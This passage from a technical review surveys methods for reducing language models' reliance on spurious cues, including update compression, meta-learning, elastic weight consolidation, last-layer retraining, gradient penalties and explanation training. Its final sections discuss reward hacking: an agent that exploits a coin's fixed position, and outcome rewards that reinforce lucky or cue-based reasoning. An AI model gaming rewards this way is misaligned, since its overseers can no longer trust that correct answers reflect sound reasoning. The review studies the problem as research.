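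The penalty's results need independent confirmation. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a strange coincidence across two models and three cues. Singh used one random seed for the main experiments. An appendix presents plots as results from other seeds, but their titles describe the variation as "illustrative".

A low overlap doesn't show that a model ignores the cue, because a classifier can add together two directions even when they are at right angles. With weights $a\,w_c+b\,w_s$, the model relies on the cue whenever $b$ isn't zero. Singh argues that the speaker prefix was present but harmless because the overlap was already below 0.01, but both models were still 11 to 14 points less accurate without the prefix than with it. A high overlap isn't always a fault either, since the words two sentences share do bear on whether one follows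 from the other, and a penalty doesn't separate legitimate overlap from the rest.

### Compressing the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, change the model only after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they take the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights and split it into simple parts with a singular value decomposition,

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

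Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. They keep the strongest parts, discard the rest and add the kept parts back to the original weights. If a matrix has 1,000 parts and they keep 10%, only the 100 strongest remain. They hypothesize that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the strong parts and weaker, less consistent patterns, including cues, in the weak parts.

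They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on online comments labelled for toxicity, MNLI, FEVER and pairs of possibly equivalent questions. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the cue and examples that don't. Compression, which kept 5% to 20% of the parts, reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The abstract claims a reduction of up to fivefold, but 68% is about threefold.

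The method doesn't require knowing the cue, but Sun and Troitskii used that knowledge to get the reported results. For each combination, they chose the share of parts that reduced the gap most within the 2-point limit. Measuring the gap requires labels showing which test examples fit the cue. Someone who didn't know the cue could measure the loss of accuracy but not the gap, so they couldn't choose the share this way.

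Compression also moves a model back towards its state before fine-tuning, which could shrink the gap even if the cue weren't concentrated in the tail. The controls suggest that this isn't the full explanation. On the toxic comments, keeping the weakest parts or a random selection lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in the gap. Training with LoRA, which limits the number of parts from the start, didn't reproduce the benefit. Still, Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of each reduction comes from removing the cue and how much from undoing the fine-tuning.

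The method looks better suited to weak cues than to strong ones. In a further experiment, the researchers put a marker in front of every negative film review and no positive one, then tested the model on reviews where the marker was uninformative. The fine-tuned model scored 51%, while the original model scored 88%. Keeping 5% of the update brought accuracy back to 87%, but only by undoing nearly everything fine-tuning had done. With a cue this strong, the model had learned nothing separate about the task that could be preserved. The result also fits Mateos Salles's suggestion that a planted token shifts the representation in one consistent direction. Such a shift would probably be among the strongest parts of the update, which compression keeps.

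### Correcting answers from the model's layers

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, read the model's developing answer from its representation at each layer and use this to decide whether to correct the final answer. They leave the representation itself unchanged. The "trajectory" is how the answer develops from layer to layer as the model processes one text, not over the course of training.

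For a yes-or-no question, the method applies the model's output layer to the hidden state at every layer. This gives a margin $m$, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It then compares an early layer, where the model first seems to commit to an answer, with the last one:

- If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the prediction alone.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a threshold $\tau$, it pushes the answer further in the same direction.
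- If they agree on "yes" but the margin has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no". It leaves a "no" of this kind alone.

The method changes the margin of the generated answer by $2\alpha$ times the early margin. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, $\tau=0.5$ and the early margin is 0.8. The method then adds 0.8 if the final margin is 2.0, but subtracts 0.8 if the final margin is only 1.0.

In the main test, Sakib and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a particular disease, covering 16 diseases in all. They asked each question twice, describing the patient once as a man and once as a woman, although gender is irrelevant to these diagnoses. The model changed its answer in 25.1% of cases overall and in 53.5% for hypertension. Correction reduced these rates to 21.5% and 38.0%. The rate fell for 14 diseases and rose for two.

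The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, the net gain was 201 out of roughly 17,000 predictions, or about 1.2 points of accuracy. Two other methods, which shift the representation itself and need pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, gained 3 and 19 correct answers on a subset where this method gained 146. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering caused a net loss of 6,206 correct answers.

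The method doesn't require anyone to name the cue, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce reliance on the cue. Part of the evidence that it does is that it corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappear when the gender changes, but only 4.9% of the others. The first kind might just be easier to correct, so Sakib and colleagues also tried pushing every error equally hard towards the right answer. This corrected 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second, so the trajectories seem to contain some information about which errors depend on gender.

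In another test, on whether a patient uses drugs, the known cues were mentions of alcohol and smoking. The share of answers that changed with these mentions fell from 31.7% to 16.8%.

The method still needs some labelled examples to set $\alpha$ and $\tau$, and it works only for questions with a fixed list of answers. All its tests used medical or biomedical texts and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the model followed a cue with growing confidence from layer to layer, this would also produce the pattern that the method reinforces, and the correction would make the cue-based answer harder to overturn.

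## Using a small balanced set to steer training

Balancing a whole training set by hand is expensive, but researchers can afford a few hundred examples on which the cue doesn't help. At the 65 cents per edit that Kaushik and colleagues paid, 500 edits would cost $325. Such a set is too small to replace the ordinary training data, so researchers have looked for ways to give it more influence on the model.

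The simplest option is to add the examples to the training set. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) did this with about 700 pairs from a larger version of FEVER's symmetric set and tested on the remaining 700 or so. On those test pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.2% and RoBERTa's from 78.3% to 87.0%. Neither model lost accuracy on ordinary FEVER items.

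Thorne and Vlachos consider these gains modest and blame dilution. With $n_b$ balanced and $n_o$ ordinary examples, the average loss is

$$L=\frac{n_b}{n_b+n_o}L_b+\frac{n_o}{n_b+n_o}L_o .$$

When mixed with FEVER's 243,000 ordinary examples, 700 balanced ones have a weight of only 0.3%. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, add that a large network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the cue everywhere else.

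### Training on one set and correcting with another

Meta-learning uses the two sets separately. The model takes a few trial steps on ordinary training examples (the *inner updates*). The method then measures the loss on a batch from the balanced set (the *outer test*) and uses it to change the parameters the trial steps started from (the *outer update*). If the model learned from the trial steps only that "a" tends to appear in correct choices, the loss won't fall on a batch where "a" appears equally often in correct and wrong choices.

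Kavumba and colleagues adapted a well-known algorithm of this kind, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which other researchers had designed for learning new tasks from a few examples. Their version, Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning, works as follows:

1. Start with the parameters $\theta$ of a pretrained language model.
2. Draw a small random batch $T$ from the balanced set.
3. Copy the parameters, so that $\theta_0=\theta$, and make $k$ inner updates to the copy. For each one, draw a new batch $B_i$ from the ordinary training set and compute
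$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_{i-1},B_i).$$
4. Compute the loss of the updated copy on $T$, and use its gradient to change the original parameters:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla L(\theta_k,T).$$
5. Discard the copy and return to step 2, until training ends.

The step sizes were $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.00001$. The outer update used Adam, an optimiser that also rescales the gradient. Drawing small batches in steps 2 and 3 avoids processing both full sets for every update. The researchers warn that $k=1$ makes training unstable, much as a batch size of 1 does in ordinary training, and that a large $k$ makes it slow. They don't report the value they used.

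To see what the outer test is meant to achieve, take a single inner update. Chew and Wang use the approximation

$$L_T(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_B)\approx L_T(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_B\cdot\nabla L_T .$$

The left side falls when the two gradients point the same way, meaning a step that helps on ordinary examples also helps on balanced ones. Suppose a model has one weight for the intended feature and one for the cue. The gradient is $(-0.5,-0.8)$ on the ordinary batch and $(-0.5,0)$ on the balanced batch. Their dot product is 0.25, all from the intended feature.

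Step 4 contains a shortcut. The updated copy depends on $\theta$ through every inner update, so the exact gradient after one update is

$$(I-\alpha H_B)\,\nabla L_T(\theta_1),$$

where $H_B$ contains the second derivatives of the loss on the ordinary batch. With a single parameter and a second derivative of 5, the factor in brackets is 0.95. *First-order* MAML replaces it with 1, so the computer doesn't have to store all the inner computations, which would be impractical for a large model.

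But this shortcut changes what the model learns from. Expanding the gradient that remains gives

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_1)\approx\nabla L_T(\theta)-\alpha H_T\nabla L_B(\theta).$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced batch. The training set affects the update only through the second term, by shifting the point at which the method measures the gradient. The algorithm as written is therefore close to fine-tuning on the small balanced set alone. Standard meta-learning ends with a round of ordinary fine-tuning, which would let the model learn from the training set directly. Kavumba and colleagues describe this round when they introduce meta-learning, but don't say whether they used it.

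### Results on COPA and Commonsense Explanation

For COPA, Kavumba and colleagues meta-trained RoBERTa on 450 original and 100 balanced items. They compared this method with ordinary training on 500 original items, adversarial training by gradient reversal on the same 500, and ordinary training on all 1,000 items of Balanced COPA, which adds a mirrored version of each original. For Commonsense Explanation, which has no balanced version, they used 288 hard and 288 easy instances for the outer test.

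| Task | Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 90.5% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| | | Adversarial | 70.0% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| | | Balanced data | 90.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| | | Meta-learned | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| COPA | RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 80.0% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| | | Adversarial | 76.3% | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| | | Balanced data | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
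| | | Meta-learned | 87.9% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Commonsense Explanation | RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 98.0% | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| | | Adversarial | 94.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| | | Meta-learned | 98.9% | 87.1% | 96.2% |
| Commonsense Explanation | RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 95.0% | 62.1% | 87.7% |
| | | Adversarial | 93.8% | 54.8% | 85.2% |
| | | Meta-learned | 97.6% | 78.6% | 93.4% |

Meta-learning has the highest score in every column, and unlike most methods described so far, it doesn't lose accuracy on the easy instances. But its lead over training on balanced data is very small on COPA's 310 hard instances. The meta-learned RoBERTa-large got 278 right, compared with 273 for the model trained on balanced data, and for RoBERTa-base the difference was one question.

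A score of 89.7% on 310 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, slightly more than the lead. In the 2019 experiments with Balanced COPA, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0% on the hard instances after training on the same 1,000 items, which would reduce the lead to two questions. Kavumba and colleagues report one score per model and don't measure variation between runs. The COPA results are better read as evidence that 100 balanced examples can improve accuracy on the hard instances about as much as 1,000.

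Meta-learning compares better with ordinary training, answering 18 more hard questions correctly with RoBERTa-large and 22 more with RoBERTa-base. More tuning probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers searched widely for good settings for ordinary training, while for meta-learning they kept the first inner step size they tried and took the outer one from ordinary training. But meta-learning also used 100 balanced examples that ordinary training did not, and no baseline trains in the usual way on those 100 plus the 450 original items. In Thorne and Vlachos's experiment, adding balanced examples in this way raised RoBERTa's accuracy by almost 9 points. There is also no baseline fine-tuned on the 100 balanced items alone, which the first-order version of meta-learning resembles.

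It is also unclear whether RoBERTa-base relied less on cues after meta-learning. It improved on both easy and hard COPA instances, but the gap between its easy and hard scores was 9.5 points, compared with 8.7 after ordinary training and 0.3 after training on balanced data. RoBERTa-large's gap did shrink, from 6.6 points after ordinary training to 2.9 after meta-learning.

The gain of 16.5 points on Commonsense Explanation, or 74 questions, is the largest in the table and far too large to be chance. But the researchers don't explain, in the paper or its appendix, where the 288 hard instances for the outer test came from. The only split into easy and hard they describe is of the test set, which has 449 hard instances. The reported overall scores average all 2,021 test items, so the researchers didn't set any aside.

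If the 288 questions had come from the test set, the model would have trained on 64% of the hard questions it was later scored on. If it then answered all of those correctly and the rest at its old accuracy, it would score 86% on the hard questions, so the overlap could produce an even larger gain than the one reported. The researchers may well have taken the questions from the training data. In that case the comparison is fair, but it still lacks a baseline that gives hard training examples more weight in the ordinary loss, as *Just Train Twice* does.

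### Later work on the idea

No later work appears to have repeated the result on larger language models. The largest model in the original experiments, RoBERTa-large, has 355 million parameters.

Chew and Wang's experiment comes closest. They fine-tuned BERT on an altered version of CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, in which mentions of social groups predicted the label 95% of the time. Training began with 4,500 labelled comments, and a selection rule picked another 100 for labelling in each of five rounds. They either added these comments to the training set or used them as the outer test for meta-learning. Unlike Kavumba and colleagues, they also kept the ordinary loss on the initial comments, so the model learned from those directly.

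The table gives accuracy on comments where the cue points to the wrong label, averaged over three runs.

| How the 500 comments were chosen | Merged | Meta-learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| Lowest confidence of the model | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| Coverage of the unlabelled data (CoreSet) | 39.1% | 63.1% |
| Uncertainty and variety (BADGE) | 40.3% | 62.7% |

A full run took 5 hours instead of 3.5. The gains are much larger than the differences between runs, which supports the claim that merging wastes a small informative set. However, random comments also gave a gain of 9 points, although a random selection contains about as small a share of counterexamples to the cue as the original data. Part of the gain must therefore have another source. One possible source is the extra weight, because each batch of 100 counts as much in this loss as the initial 4,500 comments together.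 Merging the 500 comments with the same extra weight would have tested this.

Chew and Wang also don't report accuracy on the easy comments, where the cue points to the right label. With only two labels, a model can gain accuracy on the other comments by losing it on these, so the results don't show whether meta-learning preserves accuracy on the easy comments.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, train a classifier without a balanced set. They build the inner and outer sets so that each class appears with one cue in the inner set and a different cue in the outer set, so a cue learned in the inner updates doesn't help in the outer test. This method requires knowing which cues each example contains.

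### A second round of fine-tuning

A simpler way to avoid dilution is to train on the ordinary data first and then continue on the balanced set alone. The danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the second round overwrites what the model learned in the first. Thorne and Vlachos limit it with *elastic weight consolidation*, a method from research on training one network on several tasks in turn. It adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to the original task:

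$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{balanced}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the first round, and $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that parameter. The researchers estimate $F_i$ by averaging the squared gradient over 2,000 original examples. With $\lambda=10^7$, the value they chose, moving a parameter by 0.001 adds 0.05 to the loss if $F_i$ is 0.01, but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.0001. The model can therefore adapt with little penalty by changing parameters that matter little for the original task.

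The table compares this with the alternatives, averaged over five runs. The equal penalty sets every $F_i$ to 1.

| Use of the 700 balanced pairs | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Merged into the training set | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Second round | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Second round, equal penalty | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
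| Second round, elastic weight consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

A second round of plain fine-tuning raised BERT's score on the symmetric pairs by 12.3 points but lowered its FEVER score by 8.1. Elastic weight consolidation kept most of the gain and nearly halved the loss. Across the settings the researchers tried, elastic weight consolidation always lost less on FEVER than plain fine-tuning did for the same gain on the symmetric pairs.

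Merging looks better in this table than in the paper's description. By the earlier rule for weighing gains against losses, elastic weight consolidation makes fewer errors than merging only if examples like the symmetric pairs make up more than 44% of the inputs BERT receives in use, or more than 53% for RoBERTa.

Some of the forgetting comes from the balanced set. The symmetric pairs lack FEVER's third label, so training only on them does nothing to reinforce predicting it. In a more extreme test with ESIM on MNLI, the extra examples dealt with antonyms and were all contradictions. Without the penalty, the model learned to answer "contradiction" every time, and its MNLI accuracy fell to just above chance. With numerical reasoning examples, whose labels were more balanced, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without the penalty and to 76.8% with it. Including every label in the balanced set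 would probably prevent part of the loss even without the penalty.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model that follows a cue may still have learned the intended feature. Suppose its last layer receives two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the cue, and weights them 1 and 2. If the intended feature is $+1$ and the cue is $-1$, the score is $1-2=-1$, so the prediction follows the cue. Training a new last layer on data where the cue is uncorrelated with the label would bring the cue's weight close to zero, without changing the rest of the network.

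Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way on the whole training set, then freeze it and discard the last layer.
2. Take new examples that the model has not trained on, and divide them into groups by label and cue. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
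3. Compute the frozen model's representations of these examples and fit a logistic regression to them. Add a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero.
4. Repeat the random draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

The table gives BERT's worst-group and average accuracy. The superficial cue is negation in MNLI and the mention of a social group in CivilComments.

| Last layer | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
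|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Retrained on examples used before | 71.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Retrained on new examples | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

On MNLI, this recovers most of the 11.8 points gained by retraining the whole network with extra weight on the worst group, a method that needs cue labels for the entire training set. A small balanced set is more useful if the model hasn't already trained on it, because the network's representations of examples it has fitted differ from those of unseen text. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 66.5% when the researchers used the examples that contradict the cue only in the second stage, compared with 58.0% when they used them in both stages.

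The method appears to work because the new examples are balanced. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on four datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments with BERT, and found no improvement over ordinary training when the two sets were equally imbalanced. They also showed that two variants that need no group labels help by making the held-out data more balanced, in one case by giving more weight to examples the first model gets wrong.

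The balanced set for MNLI is larger than the one in the COPA experiment. MNLI's smallest group of new examples has 613 items, so each fit uses about 3,700 examples, 613 from each of six groups, drawn from a much larger labelled pool. The evidence that a few hundred examples can be enough comes from image classification. On Waterbirds, fitting the layer on about 500 images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Without the penalty on weights, it rose only to 87.7%, because the layer took 2,048 inputs per image and could easily overfit.

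The method also can't recover a feature the network never learned. In tests on artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually read the intended feature from the frozen representation, but not when the cue had agreed with the label on every training example and the intended feature was much harder to learn.

### Choosing a method

Merging the balanced set into the training data is the natural method to try first, because it requires no new training technique and did not reduce accuracy on FEVER. Another option is to give the balanced examples more weight in the loss, but none of these comparisons includes that baseline.

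With about 100 examples, the options are meta-learning and a second round of fine-tuning. Meta-learning is the better choice if performance on the easy instances must not drop, but the evidence for it is one set of unrepeated runs. Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation is easier to set up, and Thorne and Vlachos tested it on ESIM with as few as 25 examples. With several hundred examples per group, last-layer retraining is a good option if the model already represents the intended feature. Fitting a new last layer is a quick way to check whether it does.

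The costs in computing differ more for large models:

- Last-layer retraining runs the network once over the new examples and then fits a small classifier.
- Elastic weight consolidation took nearly five minutes for BERT on one graphics card, about half of it spent on estimating the sensitivities again before each pass through the data. It has to store the old value and the sensitivity of every parameter, which for a model with 8 billion parameters is about 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
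- Meta-learning computes $k+1$ gradients for each outer update and keeps a second copy of the parameters throughout training.

A method is also unsuitable if it loses more accuracy on easy instances than the user can tolerate. BERT makes fewer errors on FEVER with elastic weight consolidation than with no intervention if more than 31% of the inputs it receives in use resemble the symmetric pairs. For last-layer retraining, the threshold is about 7% of inputs resembling the worst group on MNLI and 25% on CivilComments.

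Whichever method they choose, researchers need to keep some of the balanced examples for testing. With 200 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost 3 points, so a few hundred examples are enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

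## Supervising the reasoning as well as the answer

Most of the methods so far need examples on which the cue fails, because when the cue works, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known case from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. An agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. Looking for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run to the right.

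Feedback on the reasoning can supply the missing information. A person can mark the parts of an input that shouldn't matter, write down why an answer is correct, or check each step of a solution.

In a small arithmetic problem, a class has four tables of six children, three children are absent today, and the solver must find how many are present. The table shows scores for three solutions by outcome (1 if the final answer is right) and by step (the share of steps that are right).

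| Solution | First step | Second step | Outcome score | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 3 = 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Two errors that cancel | 4 × 6 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 1 | 0 |
| One slip at the end | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 3 = 20 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second solution makes two mistakes that cancel out. It multiplies wrongly, which makes the total six too low, then adds the absent children instead of subtracting them, which makes the answer six higher. With five children absent, the same mistakes would give 23 instead of 19. Outcome scoring gives this solution the same score as the sound one, and gives both a higher score than a solution with a single mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning models, calls such a case a "lucky guess". It has a separate category for reasoning that looks as if the model worked backwards from the answer.

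### Penalizing sensitivity to irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the features of each training example that shouldn't influence the answer, and penalize the model for being sensitive to them. They measure sensitivity with the *input gradient*, which is how much the output changes when a feature of the input changes slightly. Their loss is

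$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small.

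Suppose there are two classes, and the model's score is the sum of an intended feature with weight 1 and a cue with weight 2. If both features equal 1, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.953. The cross-entropy is only 0.05, but with $\lambda_1=1$ the penalty on the cue is 3.28. Lowering the cue's weight to 0.2 reduces the probability to 0.769 and raises the cross-entropy to 0.26, but the penalty drops to 0.01. The total, leaving out the third term, falls from 3.33 to 0.27. Training can therefore reduce the model's reliance on the cue even with an example where the cue points to the correct class, so the training set needs no counterexamples.

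Ross and colleagues confirmed this on small artificial images that a network could classify perfectly by either of two rules. With ordinary training, the network always learned the rule based on the four corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule. This required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

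They also put a grey square in one corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, the network matched the 96% test score of the same network trained on ordinary digits.

As with gradient reversal, validation data that contain the cue are poorly suited to choosing the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the network did no better than guessing.

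The annotations have to come from someone who knows what is irrelevant. Ross and colleagues cite a model that predicted hospital readmission after pneumonia and treated asthma as a sign of low risk. In the records, patients with asthma had done better because they received better care. A doctor would recognize the mistake, but test accuracy on the same records would not reveal it.

Applying the method to language models is harder. Ross and colleagues' text classifier had one input for each of 5,000 words and word-like strings, and its gradients were easy to read. "Church" counted towards Christianity and, less sensibly, "edu" counted towards atheism. The researchers did not test whether marking such words improved the classifier. A language model turns each word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing individually, and the researchers warn that irrelevant features are difficult to mark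 in such inputs.

An annotator could mark all the numbers that represent a word as irrelevant, but this doesn't suit words the task needs, such as "not", or cues that involve several words, such as word overlap. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and replacing a word is a large change, so a model could have a low gradient penalty and still change its answer when the word is replaced.

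When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. After each one, they mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and train the next. An expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most sense. On the digits, the second model recovered the ordinary accuracy, though some later ones went back to using the squares. On the text data, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next.

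*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reported that its method of learning from given reasons did better than a gradient penalty on all three of its datasets with planted cues.

### Training on written explanations

An annotator can also explain an answer in ordinary language. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned models to write a short explanation before each answer. For example, before a model answers whether it makes more sense to jump into a pool in a snowsuit or a swimsuit on a hot day, it has to write that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather.

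The experiments used four datasets that already had human-written explanations. In CREAK, the model judges whether a claim is true. e-SNLI is a version of SNLI with explanations, used here with the labels reduced to two. In ComVE, the model picks the more sensible of two sentences, and in SBIC, it decides whether a social media post is offensive.

The researchers planted cues by selecting training examples. In each training set of 1,000, all 500 examples with one label had a certain property and none of the other 500 did. The four main properties were the length of the input, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups of similar texts. The 500 test items came from the original data, where the property hardly predicts the label. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), averaged over the four cues.

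| Dataset | No cue, answer only | No cue, with explanations | Cue, answer only | Cue, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cue, and helped most where ordinary fine-tuning had made the model rely heavily on the cue. The correlation between the cue and the model's predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.18 on e-SNLI and from 0.54 to 0.23 on CREAK, but the models still used the cues to some extent. When the offensive posts were the longer ones, accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the correlation was still 0.67. The model had probably learned to write that a post was offensive because it was long.

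The overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure, because individual results are uncertain. Ordinary fine-tuning on e-SNLI with the verb-tense cue scored 76.0% in the main experiment but 85.8% in a later comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which is about as large as the average gain on CREAK. For SBIC, the paper gives an average correlation of 0.161 with explanations, but its four separate values average 0.287.

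The method may work partly because the loss now covers every word of the explanation. The cue predicts the label perfectly, but it is little help in predicting whether an explanation should mention snowsuits or the Liberty Bell. To write a fitting explanation, the model has to use the content of the input, and the label then follows easily from the explanation.

Ludan and colleagues tested how much an explanation's content matters by swapping explanations between examples with the same label, so that they no longer fitted the input. On CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues, the swapped explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the original ones. Most of the gain therefore depends on relevant content. The rest may come from the extra task of writing an explanation, which the researchers suggest could distract the model from the cue.

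A language model can write most of the explanations. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten examples with human explanations, then had it explain the remaining examples given their correct labels. Training on GPT-3's explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

Small models benefit less from explanations. Averaged over all datasets and five cues, explanations raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 model but by 1.8 for the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. When there was no cue, they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points, probably because it wrote poor explanations.

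The cue also has to be strong for explanations to help. On e-SNLI, with the groups of similar texts as the cue, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label exceeded 0.8, which in a balanced dataset means that the two agree more than 90% of the time. Even "did not", which tops FEVER's list for refuted claims, is a weaker cue than that. For such cues, ordinary fine-tuning may work as well or better.

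### Scoring every step or only the answer

Ludan and colleagues' model learns to imitate explanations it is given. In reinforcement learning, a model instead writes its own solutions and learns from their scores. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer, while *process supervision* scores each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared process supervision with outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues measured how often final answers were wrong and, separately, how often solutions with right answers contained wrong reasoning. Outcome supervision was enough to achieve a low rate of wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels. Process supervision, or an approximation of it, helped achieve a low rate of wrong reasoning. They recommend scoring outcomes when a reliable and complete check of the answer exists, and scoring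 the process otherwise, for example in education, where the steps matter as much as the result.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) applied process supervision to harder mathematics problems by collecting human judgments of individual steps and training a reward model on them. Checking steps takes more work than checking answers, since a ten-step solution needs up to ten judgments instead of one. A reward model reduces this work but may itself learn superficial cues.

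Researchers now often train reasoning models with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. They disagree about whether this also improves the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does.

A short calculation shows when this should be true. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's solutions to a problem have sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$ and flawed reasoning with probability $b$. The average reward is $qa+(1-q)b$, and many training methods reinforce a solution in proportion to how far its reward exceeds this average. For sound solutions the excess averages

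$$a-\big(qa+(1-q)b\big)=(1-q)(a-b),$$

and for flawed ones it averages $-q(a-b)$. Rewarding answers therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $a>b$, even though nobody checks the steps.

Suppose a fraction $q=0.4$ of solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the correct answer with probability $a=0.9$, while flawed ones do so with probability $b=0.2$. Sound solutions then earn 0.42 more than the mean reward on average, and flawed ones earn 0.28 less. But 12 of every 48 rewarded solutions are still flawed ones with lucky answers, so a quarter of what training reinforces is wrong reasoning that step scores would exclude.

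An accurate cue can reverse the effect. If following the cue gives the right answer 95% of the time and the intended reasoning only 85%, the excess is −0.06 for sound reasoning and +0.04 for the cue, so training moves the model towards the cue. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely, because with four choices even a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Asking for a free-form answer, as Chandak and colleagues do when they grade models, lowers $b$ and brings outcome rewards closer to rewarding good reasoning.

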